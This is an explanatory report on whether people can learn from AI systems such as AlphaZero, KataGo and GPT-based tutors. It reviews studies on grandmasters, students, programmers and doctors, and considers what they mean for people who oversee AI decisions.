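The gap may shrink, because there is a limit to how well anyone can play Go. Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, because the top programs can barely beat each other and their mistakes in those games often lose only a tenth of a point. If he is right, the programs have little left to gain, and people could narrow the gap just by continuing to learn. The engineer at the grid company can't count on that, since nobody knows how much better next year's scheduling system might be.

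## Can grandmasters learn concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

Four of the world's best chess players became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after about an hour of studying examples of its ideas. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles beforehand and 24 of 52 new ones afterwards. The experiment had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the particular ideas they studied.

Go professionals had to decide what to study and work out why a program preferred its move. Schut and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people might not know, kept those that seemed teachable, and gave grandmasters example positions for each. If this works, an overseer can learn from the system without waiting for it to make a surprising decision.

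### How to find an idea inside a network

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, produces 16,384 activations. The researchers assume that a weighted sum of these numbers can measure how strongly an idea is present. The list of weights is a *concept vector*, a direction in the activations that stands for one idea the network uses.

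To find the weights for an idea that nobody has named, they used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many lines of play, each a sequence of moves and replies, then chooses one and rejects the others. If an idea lies behind that choice, it should be more present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The method therefore looks for the vector v that solves this problem:

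minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t steps along the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a rejected line, and T is the number of steps compared. The dot stands for the weighted sum. The method finds the smallest set of weights that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected line at every step.

"Smallest" refers to the L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, which is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it low pushes most weights to zero, so the vector uses only a few activations. Suppose a network had three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen line and 2, 1 and 3 on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the lines scores of 5 and 1. The weights (1, 1, 0) also score the chosen line higher, by 7 to 3, but their norm is 2 instead of 1, so the method selects the first set. Weights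 of zero would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working version has to exclude them, for example by requiring the chosen line to win by some margin.

Many unrelated vectors would fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points. They excluded rejected lines that AlphaZero had rated almost as highly as the chosen one. They also ran the comparison with the inequality reversed, because a plan can be good for what it avoids, such as losing a piece.

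The researchers first tried the method on ideas that already have names. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the layer 19 vectors satisfied about 92% of comparisons held back for testing for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles, and 76% for features that the chess program Stockfish calculates. When the researchers nudged AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a theme's vector, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these vectors affect how it plays.

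A vector can still combine two ideas that tend to occur together. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, showed this with artificial images. When red shapes were more often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled. Researchers can notice this problem in images by checking the labels, but they have no labels for an idea that only AlphaZero uses.

### Which ideas passed the filters?

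Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, when it was already very strong. They compared the final version with one 75 Elo points weaker and searched only the 3,974 positions, from 1,308 games, where the two chose different moves. Many of the vectors they found still described something people already knew or fitted only one position, so they applied two filters.

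The first filter kept concepts that another network could learn. For each vector, the researchers collected *prototypes*, example positions in which the concept decides the best move. The student network had to understand chess but not the concept, so they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of the test positions. They trained this student to copy the final network's move preferences on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

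The students learned much faster from prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. But training on prototypes also improved their play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. The students evidently learned some general chess along with the concept, and the grandmasters could have too.

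This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues report that figure when describing how they chose the student, so the filter may have removed some concepts because no suitable student existed and others because the student failed to learn them.

The second filter kept concepts that were better described by AlphaZero's games than by human ones. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from grandmasters' games. From each set, they extracted basic patterns of activation that can be scaled and added together to build more complex ones. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of AlphaZero's patterns and from k human patterns:

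novelty = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

A concept passed only if its novelty was above zero for every value of k tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that survived the first filter.

There was some reason to expect new ideas in AlphaZero's games. In layer 19, activations from its positions varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human positions. The raw positions were about equally varied. But the filter compares AlphaZero with the games people have played, so it may let through ideas that people know but rarely get to use. More direct evidence comes from the grandmasters, who called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

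Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 (about 1.75%) would pass both. Many of the rejected vectors were probably familiar or useless, so this low rate doesn't mean that the other 98% of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. The search also missed any idea that a simple weighted sum can't capture.

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters only concepts that another neural network had already learned from examples. Their study can therefore show that some machine-only knowledge is teachable, but not how much. The concepts that are easy for a neural network to learn may also differ from those that are easy for people.

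A chess coach can reasonably teach whatever is easiest to learn, but an overseer needs to understand the idea behind the decision she is judging. If the grid engineer's schedule depends on an idea that the filters would have rejected, lessons on other ideas may not help her judge it.

### The lesson and the results

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut and colleagues thank in the 2023 version of the paper. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each studied three or four concepts. No two players had the same set, so the study covered 13 concepts in all.

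The researchers asked the grandmasters, who worked at home, to spend two hours on 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, choosing a move and writing down their thoughts. The grandmasters then had one hour to study AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, about four to five minutes per puzzle. The solutions showed the moves AlphaZero predicted and a few alternatives. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts, or say which puzzles shared one. Finally, the grandmasters spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

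The researchers marked an answer correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave the wrong reason for the move.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
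| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The 2025 version gives the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the improvement of six percentage points it reports and the 44% in the 2023 version. Either score gives nearly the same total.

All four grandmasters solved more puzzles after the lesson, but one player accounted for nearly half of the gain. The grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's idea in more than half the puzzles afterward.

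### One lesson that worked and one that failed

One concept involved making the opponent's position slightly worse before starting the main plan. In a puzzle from the first test, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took two moves instead of one, but it drew the pawn out of the shelter around Black's king.

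Because of that small change, AlphaZero could give up its queen, the most powerful piece, for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that stopped a black knight from advancing and prepared to push a pawn sheltering AlphaZero's king. Players usually leave such pawns alone. The grandmaster understood the idea after reading the solution but called the pawn push "not natural".

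The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one, the solution was to attack with a bishop and tie a black rook to defending a pawn before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, a bishop move prevented the opponent's planned pawn advance and made the player's pieces more active.

These solutions have something in common, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what makes them a single concept. They compared the concept's vector with vectors for known ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but such links were common, connecting 29% of all possible pairs in their comparison. The grandmaster may have learned AlphaZero's concept or only learned to look for a useful small move first.

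A second concept involved playing with fewer pieces or pawns in return for more space. In the first test, AlphaZero was a pawn behind and slowly advanced the pawns in front of its own king rather than hurrying to win the pawn back. The grandmaster chose the same first move but missed a quiet queen move later in the plan.

After the lesson, the grandmaster got a new puzzle for this concept wrong. AlphaZero pushed a pawn at the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept Black's extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed after that move and kept advancing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

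The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move and foreseen the reply, but judged the resulting position differently. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players were overthinking and fell back on more familiar strategies.

That is a bad sign for oversight, which depends more on judging proposals than on thinking of them. The grandmasters often seem to have gone wrong in their judging.

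### How much of the gain came from the concepts?

The improvement is probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. They also report that scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. Given those changes and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If we count only the direction of each change, eight of the ten scores that changed went up, and a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in ten flips about 5% of the time.

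The puzzles before and after the lesson were different because otherwise the players could have remembered the answers. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so neither test should have been systematically easier. But each test had only four puzzles per concept, and a couple of easy ones could change the result for that concept.

The lack of a control group is more serious. No grandmaster took the second test without a lesson, or after studying unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The student networks had a comparison of that kind, but the grandmasters didn't, so we can't tell whether they improved because they learned a concept or because they had spent two hours warming up on similar puzzles.

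The lesson may also have taught the grandmasters to expect strange answers. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero ignored an obvious attack and improved a distant piece, a player might start looking for such moves everywhere. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players are less susceptible because they already look for unusual ideas. That is reasonable, but before the lesson the players had not seen which unusual ideas AlphaZero preferred in these puzzles.

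A fairly simple change to the study would be to give each grandmaster the second test on some concepts they had studied and some they had not. If they improved more on the concepts they had studied, the prototypes had taught them something specific, whereas equal improvement on both would mean they had learned something general.

Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. In one puzzle, the game was heading for a draw, and AlphaZero forced it immediately. A grandmaster wrote that this was "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves also led to a draw but gave the opponent a chance to make a mistake. In another puzzle, the position was drawn and several moves were equally good. Schut and colleagues describe this puzzle as a shortcoming of their method.

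The researchers did not require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, because this would have favoured short-term tactics over strategy. As a result, a player could lose a point for an equally good move, or gain one by learning which of several equally good moves AlphaZero tends to choose. That would help them predict AlphaZero's moves, but it wouldn't necessarily make them a stronger player.

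Nobody tested whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas months later or used them in games. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the 2023 version as showing that grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero, which goes beyond what the study measured. The Go research did measure professionals' play in real games, over several years, but couldn't identify which ideas they had learned.

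Schut and colleagues call their human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept. They add that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that a concept a network can learn may still be hard for people. They also think more study time, or a chance to play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, might have helped. They did not publish individual answers, to protect the players' privacy.

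The grandmasters most likely learned something real about how AlphaZero plays, but it is much less certain that they learned the 13 concepts. Even a general lesson would be interesting, because these players had already trained with strong chess programs for years and still improved after an hour with examples.

### Do chess networks keep using human ideas?

Teaching is easier if the teacher and the student already share many concepts, as AlphaZero and human players do. But research on a different network suggests that human concepts may become harder to find in its later layers, where it selects a move.

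In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They tested whether they could use its activations to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight on a square where it is hard to dislodge. One of their methods, adapted from the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues, was right about 80% to 85% of the time for well-defined concepts in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, its accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

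Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, which makes memorised openings useless. They had experts label 240 positions and applied vectors fitted to ordinary chess. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For well-placed knights, it fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract ideas. Part of the drop could also come from the vectors, which may have picked up features that occur only in ordinary chess.

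Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as "alien" and argue that networks become less human-like as they become better at chess. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because it compares early and late layers of one network rather than weaker and stronger networks. The later layers may also simply discard information that is no longer needed, such as who controls the centre once the network has nearly selected a move.

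AlphaZero doesn't seem to fit the pattern either. Schut and colleagues tested vectors for themes from the puzzle collection that Lomasov and colleagues used for ordinary chess. The vectors worked in about 92% of comparisons in layer 19 and 90% in layer 23, both near the end of the network. The two teams' results aren't directly comparable, because Schut and colleagues compared good lines of play with bad ones, while Lomasov and colleagues compared positions with and without a concept. Still, the results give little reason to think that strong networks inevitably lose human ideas.

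If some systems do come to rely less on human ideas, an explanation in familiar terms might leave out what determines the move. Prototypes partly avoid this problem because the learner sees what the system does without needing a name for it. But nobody can easily check whether the learner has understood the right idea, as the grandmasters' lesson showed.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but researchers could use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Finding enough of the world's best players who are willing to spend five hours on puzzles is probably harder. A study with weaker players would be easier to run and could have a proper control group, but it would provide less evidence about knowledge that no person has.

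In a related project, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain in words why Stockfish, a strong chess program, preferred one move to another. Each model had to write a rule that was true of positions after the better move and false of positions after the weaker one. Press and Golubev then tested the rules on new positions. Some of these came after the better move and a later mistake that lost the advantage, so a good rule should be false there.

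Most of the rules failed. One failed rule was that Black had a pawn on a certain square. It fitted the original examples but was still true after the advantage had disappeared, so it didn't explain the advantage. Fable 5, one of the strongest models, averaged only 3.1%.

Press and Golubev then had the models build a collection of general rules by testing their proposals on 200,000 positions. For each move, their method picked the rules that best separated the good continuations from the bad. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the best of any model. The score is a rule's lowest accuracy across three groups of eight positions. This is a large improvement but still a poor result, because a rule that answered at random would score about 35% on average.

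Most of the rules also used ideas that chess players already know, such as having more pieces or keeping both bishops. The method doesn't look inside Stockfish, and Press and Golubev don't claim that its explanations match the program's reasoning. The method is therefore less suited than concept vectors to finding knowledge that only machines have, but its explanations are much easier to read.

Fifteen titled players compared the new explanations with the models' original ones and preferred the new ones in 60% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference. They also didn't solve any positions after reading the explanations, so the study didn't test whether they had learned anything.

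## When does learning from AI leave people more skilled on their own, and when less?

People who try a problem themselves and then get feedback from AI usually end up at least as skilled as people who practise without it. Those who mostly get answers from AI tend to do worse once they lose access to it. The best evidence comes from experiments that compare groups on a test taken without AI, which the grandmasters' study could not do because it had no control group. But many of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and they mostly involved skills that many people already have.

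### A tutor that corrects how people plan

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to find the best way to plan in a simple game, then trained people to plan that way. The player moves a spider through a web in three steps, winning or losing virtual money at each location. The amounts are hidden, but before moving she can reveal any of them for $1 each. The first step changes her total by at most $4, the second by at most $8 and the third by $24 or $48.

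The best strategy is to look at the far ends of the web first. If one holds $48, the player should stop looking and go there, since the amounts on the way are small by comparison. People who practised without help started at the far end in only about two-thirds of their test rounds.

To score a player's planning, the algorithm treats each look at a location, and the decision to stop looking, as a separate step. It calculates how much she can expect to earn, after paying for her looks, if she takes a given step and plans perfectly from then on. The score for each step is:

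loss = value of the best available step − value of the step she took

This formula is much like the Decision Quality Index, but it scores a step in the player's thinking rather than a move on the board. After a poor step, the tutor highlighted the location the player should have inspected and made her wait before continuing. The wait grew with the loss, and a player who moved without inspecting anything had to wait 42 seconds.

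Callaway and colleagues compared this tutor with feedback on moves, such as "You should have gone left", and with practice alone. After ten practice rounds, everyone took a test without feedback. Scores run from 0 for a random path to 100 for the best possible play, or a close approximation of it. Each row below is a separate experiment with 151 to 1,380 participants.

| Unaided test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
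|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game, same day | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web with no simple pattern | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

People who trained with the tutor did best in every test and were still well ahead on the longer game a day later. Their advantage was much smaller on the road trip, where their lead over the group with feedback on moves could easily have been due to chance.

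Feedback on moves probably failed because the amounts in the game change every round. Learning that left was the right way to go last time doesn't help next time, whereas looking at the far ends first always does. Feedback helps when it concerns something that will come up again. For example, a Go player who learns the best move in a common corner position can play it again next week.

The road trip test shows that it is hard to apply a lesson in a new setting. Participants had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport. Hotel prices varied most in those cities, so it again helped to check the end of the trip first. Nearly everyone who trained with the tutor had learned to do this in the web game, and before the test the researchers asked them how their lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Yet they checked an airport hotel first on only 46% of the trips, against 39% for people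 who had practised without feedback. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in real life, where nobody presents the lesson and the new task in the same session.

In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. They had learned the strategy but not when to use it. An overseer with the same problem might reject a good schedule for breaking a rule that doesn't apply.

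Another experiment, with 417 people, tested the tutor's two kinds of feedback, showing the correct step and making people wait after mistakes, both separately and together. People who got both scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for those who got neither. Those who only had to wait scored 77.7 and those who only saw the correct step scored 71.8, and neither group differed significantly from the group with no feedback. Seeing the correct step seems to have taught people little unless they also had to wait after mistakes.

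A shorter lesson can also help. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, compared people's choices in a series of decisions with those of the best policy. Their algorithm then picked the one tip that would correct the difference that hurt performance most. For the grid engineer, such a tip might be to check August demand first. The tips improved people's performance more than intuitive alternatives did, and participants combined them with their own experience to find further strategies.

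*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) belongs to the same line of work. But if people make better decisions with a tip or decision aid in front of them, that counts as learning only if the improvement continues after they put it away.

### Students with a chatbot

The researchers in these studies designed their systems to improve people's decisions, but most people use AI to get something done, and any learning is a side effect. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when students can use AI while they study mathematics.

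The trial involved nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, says the students practised problems on material they had already covered, using their notes and textbook. Some also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4, which would give them the answer. Others had GPT Tutor, which the researchers had instructed to give hints instead. Everyone then took a test without AI.

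Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than those without AI, according to Tech & Learning, but 17% worse on the test. According to The Hechinger Report, students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly, but their test scores only matched those of students who had practised alone.

Hints from AI were clearly less harmful than answers, but no better than working from a textbook. Practice scores were a poor guide to learning, because the group that more than doubled its practice score gained nothing on the test. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

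Hints from a chatbot can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no help with algebra and statistics problems. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, and about as much as those with the tutors' hints. An AI system may also help by choosing what people practise. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* describes a randomised trial of a tutor that personalised the problems, but the article is a second-hand account and the result needs checking.

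### Adults who lose their assistant

GPT-5 had effects similar to those of the older GPT-4. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Half or slightly more of the participants in each experiment had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to every problem. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

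In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for the control group, who never had it. The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with weak arithmetic in the AI group could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group, but only 6 of the 191 with AI.

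In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone's arithmetic before introducing the assistant and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to six points, 71% against 77%. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points, 76% against 89%.

Some of the problem came from people giving up. Participants could skip any question, and those who had used AI skipped more in all three experiments, though the difference in the second was small enough to be due to chance. The extra skipping accounts for about half of each gap in correct answers, and the rest comes from extra wrong answers. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so people with more at stake might persist longer.

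Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the assistant:

| Group | Share of the AI group | Solved on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly wanted answers | 61% | 65% |
| Wanted hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, never had AI | | 77% |

People who asked for hints may have differed from other participants to begin with, so their results don't show that asking for hints protects skills. The people who ignored the assistant did the same practice as the control group but scored 12 points higher, so they must have differed from the average participant in some way, such as being more determined, even though the groups' earlier test scores were similar. The school trial is better evidence on hints, because it assigned them to students at random.

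Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the loss would last until the next day. They cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. The people who asked for answers also may not have lost any skill they had before, because the control group got more practice at solving fractions over the whole experiment.

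### Programmers learning a new library

The skill closest to oversight in these trials is debugging, or finding out why code fails. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

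Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points instead of 17. Either way, the loss was large compared with the benefit, because the assistant saved only about two minutes on average, and that saving could have been due to chance.

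The groups differed most on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how Trio code goes wrong. A programmer whose assistant writes working code sees fewer errors and gets less practice diagnosing them. This is a small-scale example of Bainbridge's irony, except that these programmers had never learned the skill.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

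| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

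The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The best score comes from only two people, and everyone chose their own way of working, so we can't tell from the table whether a programmer who usually has AI write everything would learn more by asking questions. The results suggest that people can use an assistant without learning less, but there is little sign that it helped anyone learn more than they would have alone.

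Other research has found that gains made with AI often disappear when people stop using it. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance on writing tasks but not on later tasks they did themselves. They also describe work by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants could do more data science with AI but lost the extra ability without it. These people may not have lost any skill, but they hadn't gained any either.

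### Doctors after months of AI use

All the trials so far involve people learning or practising something for a short time. Deskilling means that experts lose skills they already had. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called polyps. Detection software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor works.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, when the doctors used it for some of their other patients. The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp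 that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

That would be a serious loss, since doctors can't remove adenomas they miss. But the study had no control group and covered only 795 examinations before the change and 648 after it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for some other reason.

A newer study found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

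| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their detection rate seems to have stayed higher afterwards than before AI, but the patients in the last period were also older and more likely to have symptoms. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from before AI. So months of seeing polyps marked did not clearly make the doctors better at finding them on their own. But three of the seven doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss.

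Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, deskilling might be temporary, and doctors might recover once they have to work without AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have kept their skills because they never came to depend on the software. It didn't help them find more polyps, and some doctors found its alerts disturbing.

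The results may not conflict. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a larger polyp fell by 7% (interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). A fall of 15 or 20% would fit both. Experts may well lose some unaided skill when they use AI routinely, but two studies of 32 doctors can't establish how much or for how long.

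### Which conditions matter?

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one condition.

| Study | Who tried first | What the AI gave | Aim of the session | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callaway and colleagues | Learner | Corrections | Learning | Better than practice alone |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Learner | Hints | Revision | Same as practice alone |
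| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Often the AI | Answers | Revision | Worse than practice alone |
| Liu and colleagues | Often the AI | Answers or hints | Solving problems | Worse than practice alone |
| Shen and Tamkin | Often the AI | Code or explanations | Finishing quickly | Worse than practice alone |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Both at once | Alerts | Treating patients | Worse than before |
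| Pedersen and colleagues | Both at once | Alerts | Treating patients | No clear change |

The evidence is strongest for trying a problem before seeing the answer. In the school trial, students used the same underlying model but were randomly assigned to a version that gave answers or one that didn't, and only those given answers did worse than the control group. The control groups in Liu and colleagues' experiments also had close to ideal practice, because they could skip a problem but couldn't ask for the answer, and they saw the correct solution immediately after submitting a wrong one.

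The evidence that giving reasons helps people learn is weaker. Callaway and colleagues' tutor showed people which step was better without explaining why, and they still learned a good strategy. But that strategy fits in one sentence, and people can probably work out the reason for it after a few rounds. The researchers expect more complex lessons to need explanations. A learner who knows why a rule works also has a better chance of noticing when it doesn't apply, which people in the follow-up experiment struggled to do.

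None of these trials compared quick feedback with slow feedback. Callaway and colleagues cite earlier research to support their view that experience teaches well only when feedback is prompt, reliable and about the right thing. They mention financial investment, college admissions and the diagnosis of mental disorders as fields where feedback often doesn't meet these conditions. Many AI oversight jobs will have the same problem.

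Wanting to learn helps less than one might expect. The students in Turkey were revising, and the programmers knew that a quiz was coming, but both groups could get an answer in seconds. The programmers were also told to work as fast as possible. A reviewer with a deadline is in much the same position, but usually has no quiz to prepare for.

### Why Go professionals learn and most reviewers don't

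When a Go professional reviews her own games with an AI program, she has chosen each move before she sees the program's evaluation of it. Shin Jin-seo studied this way for years and could see the likely continuations of any move within seconds.

A professional also can't take the program into a tournament, so memorising an answer she doesn't understand helps only until her opponent plays something unexpected. She earns less money and fewer ranking points when she loses, so she has a strong reason to do the tiring part of the work herself.

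The engineer at the grid company has none of these advantages. She sees the system's schedule before she has thought of her own. She has to approve or reject it by Friday, and her manager judges her by whether the maintenance gets done.

She gets feedback on her decision in the summer, if at all. If the lights stay on, she can't tell whether the schedule was good or the weather was mild. If she rejected the schedule, she will never know what would have happened had she accepted it. And since she always has the system at work, neither she nor her manager finds out what she could do without it.

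Experience may then make the reviewer faster at approving schedules but no better at judging them. The gains Go professionals made are good evidence of what people can learn from AI under excellent conditions, but weak evidence of what a reviewer will learn just by doing her job.

### What this means for an overseer's working week

Her employer could change several of these conditions, although nobody has tested such a routine on people who oversee AI.

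Before she opens the system's schedule, the engineer could plan a few of the outages herself, writing down which week she would choose for each line and why. Doing this for every line would use up the time the system saves, so she could do it for a random sample, which also stops her from picking the easy ones. When she and the system disagree, she could run both plans through a grid simulator and get an answer in minutes rather than months.

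She also needs some practice without the system, but an occasional case may not be enough. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after the software was introduced, and their detection rate still appears to have fallen. One reason might be that doctors who miss a polyp usually don't find out. Bainbridge's advice to keep a period of manual control in each shift probably works better if someone checks the work afterwards and tells the operator what she missed.

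Finally, she should take regular tests without AI, using old schedules with known results and some unusual ones she hasn't seen. She can't rely on her own impression of her skills, since the students in Turkey thought they had learned more than they had. Her work record won't show a decline either, because the system contributes to all of her work.

Such tests need to be fairly large. If an engineer normally gets 70% right, her score on a 20-question test will vary by about ten percentage points through luck alone, so even a 15-point fall between two tests could be chance. Ten engineers taking the same tests would give the department 200 answers each time, enough to notice an average fall of 15 points. But the department might have to combine the results of several tests to notice a six-point fall like the one in Poland.

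## Does learning from an AI make people better at catching its mistakes?

People who learn from an AI probably get better at catching some of its mistakes, such as slips that contradict what it taught them. They are less likely to learn about its blind spots, the kinds of cases it consistently misjudges, because its lessons contain the same misjudgements. For example, Go players learned about one of the blind spots of KataGo, a Go program, from a second program that researchers had trained to beat it.

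The studies of Go professionals and chess grandmasters can't settle this question, because both treated a program's choices as the right answers. Suppose a professional finds a better move than KataGo's, but KataGo gives its own move a 60% chance of winning and hers 50%. Shin and colleagues would count her move as a ten-point mistake. KataGo is right so often that such cases hardly affect an average, but an overseer's job is to catch them.

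Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as a separate goal of oversight, more demanding than taking over when a system fails. They say it depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she has an effective way to intervene. Teaching can help mainly with the overseer's ability to identify errors.

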